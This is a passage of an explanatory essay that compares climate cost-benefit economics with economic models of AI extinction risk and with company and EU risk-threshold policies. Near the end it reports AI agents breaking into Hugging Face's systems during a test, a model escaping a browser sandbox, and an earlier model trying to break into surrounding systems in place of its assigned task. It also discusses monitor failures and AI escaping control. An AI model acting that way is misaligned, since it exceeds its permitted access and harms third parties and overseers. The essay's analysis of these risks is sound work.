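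On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. For most federal rules, this restored the practice that the appeals court had rejected in 2008. States can still use their own values. Aldy and colleagues reported in 2021 that New York and Illinois were basing payments to some power plants on the federal figure, and that Colorado, Minnesota and Washington required electric utilities to use it in their planning.

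### Whether a target lasts longer

Aldy and colleagues had argued that a damage estimate would survive changes of government better than a target. They pointed out that the first Trump administration had no emissions target, so its target-consistent price would have been zero. They thought regular scientific review would make it harder for a later president to undercut the social cost of carbon.

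Events in 2025 contradicted that prediction. The EPA had published a thorough scientific update barely a year before Trump abandoned the measure. But a target would not have done better in Washington. Biden's net-zero goal was a presidential pledge, and Trump dropped it and began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement on the same day he disbanded the working group.

Britain has used target-consistent carbon values since 2009, under governments of both main parties, and it made its target stricter in 2019. Parliament had put that target into law, whereas no American statute set either a national emissions target or a carbon value. British parties also broadly agreed about climate policy for most of that time, but that agreement has weakened, and in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law that contains the target. The two countries' experience suggests that legislation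 and political support matter more than the choice between a target and a damage estimate.

A target has the practical advantage that voters can understand a promise to reach net zero by 2050 and see whether the government is keeping it. Few people would notice if officials raised a discount rate by one percentage point. But a well-known target is also easy for an opposition party to campaign against.

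### Stern's growth argument and the actuaries

In his recent work, Stern focuses less on the cost of climate action. In his 2021 address, he called such action "the only sustainable story of growth" because it would bring new investment, cheaper energy and cleaner cities. He developed this argument in his 2025 book, *The Growth Story of the 21st Century*.

If Stern is right, the choice between a guardrail and an optimum matters much less. In the worked example with η = 2, the policy is worth adopting when p, the chance of catastrophe, exceeds about 2 percent. If the policy cost 0.5 percent of consumption instead of 2 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent, and if it cost nothing, any chance of catastrophe would justify it. The fall in solar, wind and battery prices supports his view for electricity and cars, but not for steel, cement and aviation. Stern argues that market failures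 have kept investors from already taking such good opportunities, so the gains depend on governments correcting those failures competently.

Others have also argued for risk management. In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body for people who assess risk for insurers and pension funds, published the report *Planetary Solvency* with climate scientists at the University of Exeter. The report warned that the world economy could lose half its GDP between 2070 and 2090, and called on governments to manage climate risk the way a financial regulator manages the risk that an insurer will fail.

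British insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This guardrail has an explicit probability of failure, 0.5 percent a year, and regulators enforce it without calculating the best level of safety for each company. They can do this because insurers can estimate their losses from long records of fires, floods and deaths. Nobody has such records for 3 or 4°C of warming, so the actuaries' figure of half of GDP depends on judgment, as Dietz and Stern's damage curves did.

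## Cost-benefit calculations of AI risk compared with Stern's criticisms

The actuaries were estimating a kind of damage that has already begun, whereas no AI catastrophe has yet occurred. Since 2023, several researchers have nonetheless calculated how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, or how much they should pay to reduce it. Their models have much in common with the ones Stern criticized, including a growth rate, a discount rate and the elasticity of marginal utility, η.

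### Faster growth and a yearly chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might also kill everyone. In his model, society chooses T, the number of years it uses this AI. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), where g is the growth rate and h is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumed that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

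One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g but adds a chance h of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measured the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(c · u′(c))

Society gains from another year of AI as long as h × v(c) is less than g. It should therefore stop at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/h

He put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so their ratio, v, starts near 6. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar does them less good and they lose more by dying. If we count consumption in multiples of today's level, v(c) is 6 + ln c when η = 1 and 7c − 1 when η = 2.

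In his simplest case, g is 10 percent and h is 1 percent, so society stops when v reaches 10. With η = 1, that happens when ln c = 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's. Reaching that level takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With η = 2, it happens when 7c − 1 = 10, or when consumption is 1.57 times today's. Reaching that level takes 4.5 years and carries a 4.4 percent chance of extinction.

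Jones said that his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent were "completely made up". The next table uses his equations and his 10 percent growth with a wider range of risks. Only the middle row comes from his paper. Each cell shows the best number of years to use the AI, then the total chance of extinction.

| Yearly risk | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |
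| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 5% | never | never | never |

The answer becomes "never" when the yearly risk, h, exceeds g/6, or 1.67 percent. Jones's second case, 2 percent, is above this threshold. Two forecasters who put the yearly risk at 1 and 2 percent would probably think they roughly agreed, but with η = 1 the optimal period of AI use is forty years at 1 percent and zero at 2 percent.

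In the top left cell, a yearly risk ten times lower leads society to accept almost twice the total risk, because it runs the AI for much longer. With η = 1 the best T is (g/h − 6)/g, so hT equals 1 − 6h/g. As the yearly risk shrinks toward zero, hT rises toward 1 and the total chance of extinction rises toward 63 percent. After 940 years, consumption would be about 7 × 10⁴⁰ times today's, which no physical economy could provide. Like DICE's damage estimate for 19°C of warming, this result comes from using a formula far outside the range where there is evidence for it.

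### A single gamble with longer lives as the prize

In a second model, Jones avoided guessing the risk. Society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and extinction either happens immediately or never. Adopting it is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below

h* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

where U₀ is total discounted welfare without the AI and U_AI is welfare with it if everyone survives.

In an example with η = 2, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and time preference and ordinary deaths together discount future utility at 2 percent a year. Then U₀ is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the last term becomes 1/(0.02 + 0.10), so U_AI is 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

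The table shows the highest acceptable risk in percent. In the last two columns the AI makes consumption infinite at once.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and rich people are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5, people live twice as long on average. With η = 2, the acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do.

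An earlier forum post, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, also found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though its author called any such estimate very speculative. The author also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will develop advanced AI and asked what people should pay to make it safer. He began by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in 2020 to deal with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

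In his model, society spends a share x of its income every year for ten years, and at the end it faces a single risk of extinction:

h(x) = (1 − φ)h₀ + φh₀e^(−αx)

Here h₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effectively spending removes that share. In the main case, h₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes α equal to 10 × ln 2, or 6.93.

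American agencies value a life at around $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person. An average person has used up a quarter of their remaining life by the time the risk arrives, and discounting at 1 percent a year brings the figure down to about 122. With η = 2, the best x solves

e^(αx) = αφh₀ × 122 × (1 − x)²

Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year to reduce AI risk, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best share to 29.5 percent.

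The size of the risk matters as much as it did in his earlier paper. Spending starts to make sense when the risk, h₀, is about 0.24 percent. At 0.1 percent, the right-hand side of the equation is below 1 even with no spending, so the best share to spend is zero. At 5 percent, the best share is about 33 percent.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, drawing h₀ uniformly from 0 to 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or spending did little good.

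### An integrated assessment model without a catastrophe

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, borrowed the name for its model from climate economics. *GATE* (2025) presents "an integrated assessment model for AI automation" with three parts. The first converts investment in chips and research into computing power, the second converts computing power into a share of human tasks that AI can do, and the third converts automation into output, some of which pays for more chips. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximize the present value of consumption.

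GATE's structure is close to DICE's, with investment in computing in place of emissions. But DICE's damage function subtracts some of the harm from economic output, while none of GATE's three parts or two optional additions includes accidents, attacks or loss of control. Users can enter a cap on large training runs or a tax on hardware. Because the model includes no danger that a cap could reduce, a binding cap can only make the planner's result worse.

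Stern made the same complaint in 2016 about energy models that estimated the cost of cutting emissions against a future with no climate damage. GATE is a reasonable tool for its purpose, which is studying how fast automation might spread, but using it to estimate the net cost of regulating AI would repeat the mistake Stern criticized.

### The probability of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, included more ways for things to go wrong. The term p(doom) is slang among AI researchers for the chance that AI ends in human extinction or something equally permanent. They split it into four probabilities:

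p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do every valuable task better than people, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they do not, p₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If all four are one half, p(doom) is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent.

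In the April 2026 version of the paper, their main case has η = 1.5, a discount rate on utility of 3 percent and 30 percent growth after a takeover. They found that people should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, which is a misprint.) If extinction were certain but delayed, people should accept it only if it came at least 196 years later. If the danger kept growing with consumption and the AI did nothing about it, people should never accept it.

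These results look much more cautious than Jones's, but most of the difference comes from how they value life. Growiec and Prettner used the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

The utility of a year of life equals zero, the same as death, when consumption C is 1, which they describe as subsistence. Their published figures fit a starting consumption of about 47,000. The unit appears to be dollars a year, and if so, life is better than death for anyone living on more than one dollar a year. With η = 1.5, a year of life at the starting consumption is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

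The next table gives the highest immediate risk people should accept with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. The last column repeats the calculation with Jones's value of life.

| η | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So one scaling choice changes the main result from 0.28 to 16 percent. A limit of 8 or 16 percent would still rule out a gamble that many AI researchers think we are taking, but it would allow several gambles that a 0.28 percent limit rules out.

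Their estimates of what people should pay to avoid the risk are less sensitive to the scaling because they use η = 1. They estimate that people should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, or about 80 percent with Jones's value of life. The economy would be growing by 30 percent a year, so after about seven years the remaining consumption would exceed today's.

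### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of AI widely known, has recently stressed the harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, in this case of ageing. In his words, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

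He counted only the interests of people who already exist, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Jones had shown why with a simpler case. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan and we do not discount the future, a risk of up to 50 percent is acceptable. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase in lifespan would justify a risk of up to 90 percent.

Waiting can still be better if it makes the AI safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent today and 1 percent of people die each year. Launching now saves 80 percent of people on average. Launching next year can save only the 99 percent who are still alive, but it is the better choice if a year's research lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For many of the inputs he tried, Bostrom found it best to build the AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. That fits this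 arithmetic if researchers learn fastest about safety when they have the finished system to study.

The result depends heavily on whom the calculation counts. Stern gave people who will live centuries from now nearly the same weight as people alive today. On that view, the loss from extinction includes all later generations, and a delay of some decades is a small loss by comparison. Bostrom's paper explicitly leaves this perspective out. He also accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could make the best date for developing it considerably later.

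### Is the AI boom taken as given?

In 2013 Stern objected to four assumptions: that warming cannot stop growth, that its damage does not last, that losses are modest at high temperatures, and that a model can cover what he considered too narrow a range of risks. Jones does not cite him in either paper, although he remarks in the 2025 paper that the same method would work for climate change or asteroids. Epoch AI borrowed a label from climate economics without discussing the dispute over it. The comparison with Stern's four assumptions is therefore new, and these modellers might not accept all of it.

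The AI risk calculations only partly share the first assumption. In both of Jones's papers growth comes from outside the model, and Growiec and Prettner try fixed rates between 5 and 40 percent. But extinction ends growth in all of these calculations, so the criticism that models let the economy grow through a catastrophe doesn't apply to them.

A narrower form of the complaint does apply, because the calculation treats the boom as certain if people survive. Growiec and Prettner's own probabilities suggest it is not. If all four probabilities are one half, there is a 19 percent chance of doom and a 6 percent chance of the boom. In the other 75 percent of cases, AI either does not arrive or does not take over. When Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk to accept, they leave those cases out and weigh the boom directly against extinction.

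The assumed growth rate matters most when η is low. In Jones's second model, reducing the assumed growth from AI from 10 to 4 percent lowers the acceptable risk from about 36 to 13 percent when η = 1, and from 4.9 to 2.5 percent when η = 2. GATE treats growth better, since its growth depends on investment, and limits on energy and heat can slow it.

### Outcomes between success and extinction

Stern's second criticism applies more fully, because in Jones's models everyone either dies or enjoys the full benefits of AI. The models leave out outcomes in which people survive but become permanently poorer, lose control of their government, or forget how to run an economy that depends on machines.

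Growiec and Prettner describe several such outcomes. People might survive but hold no power, or the AI might stop working and leave them with machines they cannot operate. But their calculations include only extinction, now or later. GATE can represent workers who lose their jobs to AI and never work again, but their poverty doesn't show up in the result because the planner looks only at the consumption of one average household.

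Adding a bad outcome short of extinction to the calculation can reverse the decision. With η = 2, an AI that has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction passes Jones's test, because the limit is 4.9 percent. Now suppose the AI might also leave people with half of today's consumption and no further growth. Welfare in that case is 5/0.02, or 250, compared with 325 without AI. If the chance of this outcome is above 7 percent, the AI fails the test.

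A deeper collapse is harder to add because the same utility function gives life no value when consumption falls to a seventh of today's American level, or about $5,700 a year, and treats life below that level as worse than death. Many people live on less than this and clearly consider their lives worth living. Modellers who want to include a ruined but surviving society will need a different function.

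### The size of the loss

Stern's best-known criticism, that damage functions are too mild at high temperatures, does not apply to most of this work. Jones, Growiec and Prettner all count extinction as the loss of everything, so they do not need a damage curve. The dismal theorem is not a problem for them either, because their calculations already include the worst possible loss, which is finite. Only GATE excludes catastrophe by assumption.

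The value of "everything" still depends on discounting. At Jones's rate of 2 percent, all of future life is worth about 50 years of life at today's level. If AI makes consumption infinite and η = 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives for all future generations then count for so much. In the climate debate a lower rate of time preference always favoured stronger action, but here it can favour either more caution about AI or less.

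The value of life now plays much of the role that the damage function played in climate models, as the rescaling of Growiec and Prettner's result shows. Economists have better data on it than on 6°C of warming, since they can observe how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. But those people are accepting a small risk to themselves, and everyone else would survive if they died. Jones acknowledged that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people disagree. Stern's warning about converting deaths into money and adding them up also applies here.

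### Guesses about the probability

The fourth assumption was too narrow a range of risks. Jones's 2023 paper uses single values for the yearly risk, which he acknowledged were guesses. In 2025 he used a distribution instead, but capped it at 2 percent in the main runs. He also cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. When he raised the cap to 10 percent, average optimal spending rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP.

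A wider range does not solve the problem. Pindyck's objection to running climate models with arbitrary distributions applies more strongly to AI risk, because climate scientists at least have physical evidence about the climate sensitivity. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of p(doom) ranging from below 0.01 percent (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), and no measurement yet rules out either end.

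Calculating the highest acceptable risk, as Jones did in his second model, is more honest than inventing a probability, and it lets readers compare the result with their own guess. But the calculated limits fall within the range of disputed estimates, so they rarely settle whether the risk is acceptable. One group of experienced forecasters put p(doom) at 0.38 percent, which is above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28 percent but far below Jones's limit of 4.9 percent.

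Climate scientists could say roughly how likely 4°C of warming was, and economists argued about how bad it would be. The most important difference with AI is that modellers agree extinction would be the worst possible outcome, but nobody knows how likely it is. In both cases, an optimizing model's answer depends mainly on the number with the least evidence behind it.

### The benefits of AI and the cost of caution

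In 2016 Stern added that economists had also overestimated the cost of cutting emissions. Cost-benefit calculations of AI risk could err in either direction.

These calculations may overstate AI's benefits. Jones chose 10 percent growth to give AI "the benefit of the doubt". Growiec and Prettner based their figure of 30 percent on the past growth of computing power, and assumed that energy would not hold it back. *GATE* warns that leaving out the supply of training data could make its automation timelines too optimistic. But other omissions understate the benefits. *GATE* does not include AI's effect on research outside computing. Growiec and Prettner leave out the chance that AI reduces other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, though they think it could also increase them.

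Medicine probably matters more than any of these, because halving the death rate multiplies the acceptable risk by about six when η = 2. Nobody has evidence that AI will halve the death rate. If that is possible, narrower medical AI might provide some of the gain at much less risk, and that part of the gain should not count as a reason to take the larger risk.

Jones's models may also overstate the losses from caution, because in them a society that turns down the AI gives it up forever. He acknowledged this omission and said it might be best to wait until the risk is lower. A forum post that extends his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author reported that a coding error had made the program stop at a nearby answer instead of finding the best one, and that the corrected version recommended pauses in some cases where the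 original had not.

The value of a pause depends on what makes AI safer. If safety improves with time alone, waiting is enough. But if it improves only when people work on it, as solar panels became cheaper when people built them, a pause without research does not make AI safer. Jones assumed a fixed relationship between money and risk, so researchers in his model never get better at reducing risk. Optimists might expect safety research to become cheaper as solar panels did, but there is no record of its price. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), one of the newest papers, treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain, as its subtitle indicates.

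### The modellers' reply

Jones would accept much of this. He wrote in 2023 that his purpose was "not to provide a sharp answer" on whether to shut AI down, and that he used simple models to see how the answer changes with the assumptions. When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said other important factors would also have to be weighed. *GATE* likewise offers a tool for exploring scenarios.

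This is a good defence of the 2023 paper. Before reading it, few people would have guessed that infinite wealth is worth so little risk when η is 2, or that longer lives matter so much more. Stern did not object to models used this way.

It is a weaker defence of the work on spending. Growiec and Prettner call for "immediate and substantial increases" in investment in AI safety. Jones concluded in 2025 that it is best to spend a remarkably large share of GDP, though he told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Readers tend to drop such cautions. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarized his paper as a finding that the United States should spend 1 to 8 percent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. (On the same scale, 8 percent would be about $2.3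 trillion.)

The case for increasing current spending is stronger than the case for any of these totals. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. In Jones's main case, the first dollar of spending reduces the risk by an amount worth about four dollars. That dollar would still break even if the risk over ten years were 0.24 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were only a quarter as effective. Nobody has measured how effective it is, but someone who doubts that 15.8 percent of GDP is the right figure can still conclude that $50 million was too little.

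## Managing AI risk by limits instead of an optimum

Someone who distrusts every estimate of p(doom) could still follow Stern's example and choose a limit instead of calculating an optimum. The table lists what his guardrail rule requires and compares what exists for climate change and for advanced AI.

| Requirement | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to measure | Global temperature | Tests of dangerous abilities, which differ between companies |
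| A level judged too dangerous | 2°C, or preferably 1.5°C | Thresholds that developers write for themselves |
| Evidence linking the two | Physics, the geological record, long series of measurements | Expert judgment, test results, a few incidents |
| A way to stay below it | Clean energy with known prices | Safeguards of uncertain strength, or a pause |

Climate negotiators also had more institutions to help them. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, lists the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars in climate spending. Its list for keeping AI under human control starts with a handful of underfunded national safety institutes. The nearest counterpart to the IPCC is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Like the IPCC, it reviews evidence and leaves policy to governments.

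### What to measure

A regulator could set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, for the model's capabilities, or for the risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares all three. These thresholds correspond roughly to limits on emissions, temperature and damage in the climate debate.

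Computing power is the easiest to measure. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". But computing power is a poor predictor of what a model can do and an even worse predictor of the resulting harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

A risk threshold would be the most direct kind of limit. A government might say, for example, that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated amount. Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds in principle but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommended that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on those capability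 thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Capability thresholds are now the usual kind of limit on AI risk, but they lack the main advantage of a temperature limit, which is that everyone agrees on what a degree is. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, as Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They guessed that Anthropic no longer expects such attacks to be catastrophic.

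Unlike the thermometers climate scientists use, the tests also have to be replaced when models get perfect scores or may have learned the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Once a model has a perfect score, the test can't show how much better the next one is. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

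### How much risk to accept

In other dangerous industries, regulators often state the acceptable risk as a number. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and consider a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

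The British nuclear ceiling is far stricter than the results of the economic models of AI risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. Jones's highest acceptable one-time risk, 4.9 percent, equals the risk from 490 years at the ceiling. Even Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent equals the risk from 28 years.

The comparison leaves out the benefits, though. When American regulators set safety goals for nuclear power, they compared it with coal, which could supply the same electricity. AI that cured diseases would have no such substitute. Koessler and colleagues therefore thought regulators might need a cost-benefit analysis to choose the level of risk, even though limits were supposed to replace that method.

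Copying other industries would not give a single answer either. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British standard for transporting dangerous substances accepts a yearly chance of one in a million. A Swiss standard for tunnels and fixed installations accepts one in 100 billion, a limit 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues concluded that regulators have the most legitimacy to make this choice for AI, because it involves judgments about the value of lives, future generations and caution that companies now make implicitly.

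### Estimating risk without a record

Suppose a developer tests a model n times and it never does anything dangerous. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3 percent. To show in this way that an aircraft fails less than once per billion hours, its maker would need about 3 billion hours of flight without a failure.

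Aircraft engineers estimate the risk of very rare failures by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is invalid if one fault can disable all three. That is a serious problem for AI developers who use one model to monitor another, since models with similar training may miss the same problems.

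Koessler and colleagues gave further reasons for doubt. Researchers have few incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

Researchers have begun to build quantitative models of AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyberattacks that use AI. The second paper starts with an estimate of the harm attackers would do without AI, based partly on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Human experts and language models then estimate how an AI with given scores on hacking tests would change each part of the calculation. The modellers join the parts in a Bayesian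 network, which records how each quantity depends on others. They then draw random samples from the network, much as the Stern Review's team did with the PAGE model.

An invented example shows what such a calculation can do. Expected yearly harm is

number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that without AI, 50 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. Suppose that with AI, 60 groups each make 15 attacks a year and 4 percent succeed. The expected harm rises to $720 million a year, 3.6 times as much, although no single factor more than doubled.

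If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine, which gives a range of $80 million to $6.5 billion. A government with a limit of $1 billion could not tell whether AI had crossed it. If the experts were too optimistic by a factor of three about all four numbers, the true figure could be 81 times their estimate.

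This method suits cyberattacks best because they happen constantly, so modellers can compare their estimates with new losses and correct them. No comparable record exists for an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes human control. A model of those dangers could still show which steps matter most, but its overall estimate would depend on guesses that nobody could check in time.

### The European code of practice

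In 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. The European Union went further the next year with a code of practice for the AI Act. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the law. Signatories have to define measurable tiers of systemic risk in advance, based on what a model can do, and are supposed to release a model only if all of its systemic risks are acceptable.

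CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each company determines for itself how much risk is acceptable. A company that writes down its limit in advance will find it harder to make excuses for exceeding it later, but other people exposed to the risk would still prefer to have a say in what the limit is.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI considers a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

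On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September it confirmed the designation, its first at that level. Astra had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system by combining several flaws.

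OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, so the threshold did affect the company's actions. But an accident caused some of the delay. During an earlier test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to secure its own systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. The company restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

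OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and decided to release Astra even though the model had crossed the threshold. At first, it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a group of testers. Stern's guardrail rules out crossing the limit, whereas OpenAI's threshold allows the company to build a more dangerous model if it takes more precautions.

The real limit is therefore on the risk that remains after the precautions, and OpenAI did not give a number for it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, the earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but we can't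 use them to calculate the probability of a serious attack, which also depends on how many people try, how often, and how reliably OpenAI's other safeguards catch the requests that Astra does not refuse.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic introduced the first policy of this kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready, which is close to a guardrail.

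The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that promise. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

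Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. "Highly capable" means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The policy contains no promise to delay when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, although Anthropic thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for.

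Anthropic will publish a report every three to six months that describes its models' risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and another senior employee approve each report. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if its argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic moved from a limit toward weighing costs against benefits, the reverse of Stern's change. It did so because of its competitors, not because anyone had found a better way to estimate the risks.

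Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, because an earlier version of the policy let it weaken its safeguards if a competitor did not adopt equivalent ones. They thought it better to be honest about this than to retain a promise that Anthropic would not honour. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They also warned that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to leave out of its public reports.

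Revising a limit can be reasonable, and Stern wanted governments to revise theirs as evidence improved. Prospect's *The Stern Review*, an anniversary article written from within the Review team, says that dangerous tipping points now look possible at 2 to 2.5°C of warming instead of 3.5 or 4°C, which is a reason to make a temperature limit stricter. Anthropic, by contrast, relaxed its promise without claiming that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. It then revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

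Countries also choose their own climate pledges and can weaken them, as the United States has done. But independent scientists measure the temperature, and no government can change the scale they use. An AI developer sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Outside testers with a legal right of access would bring those thresholds closer to Stern's idea of a limit, even if the developer still chose them.

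### Where the comparison with climate change breaks down

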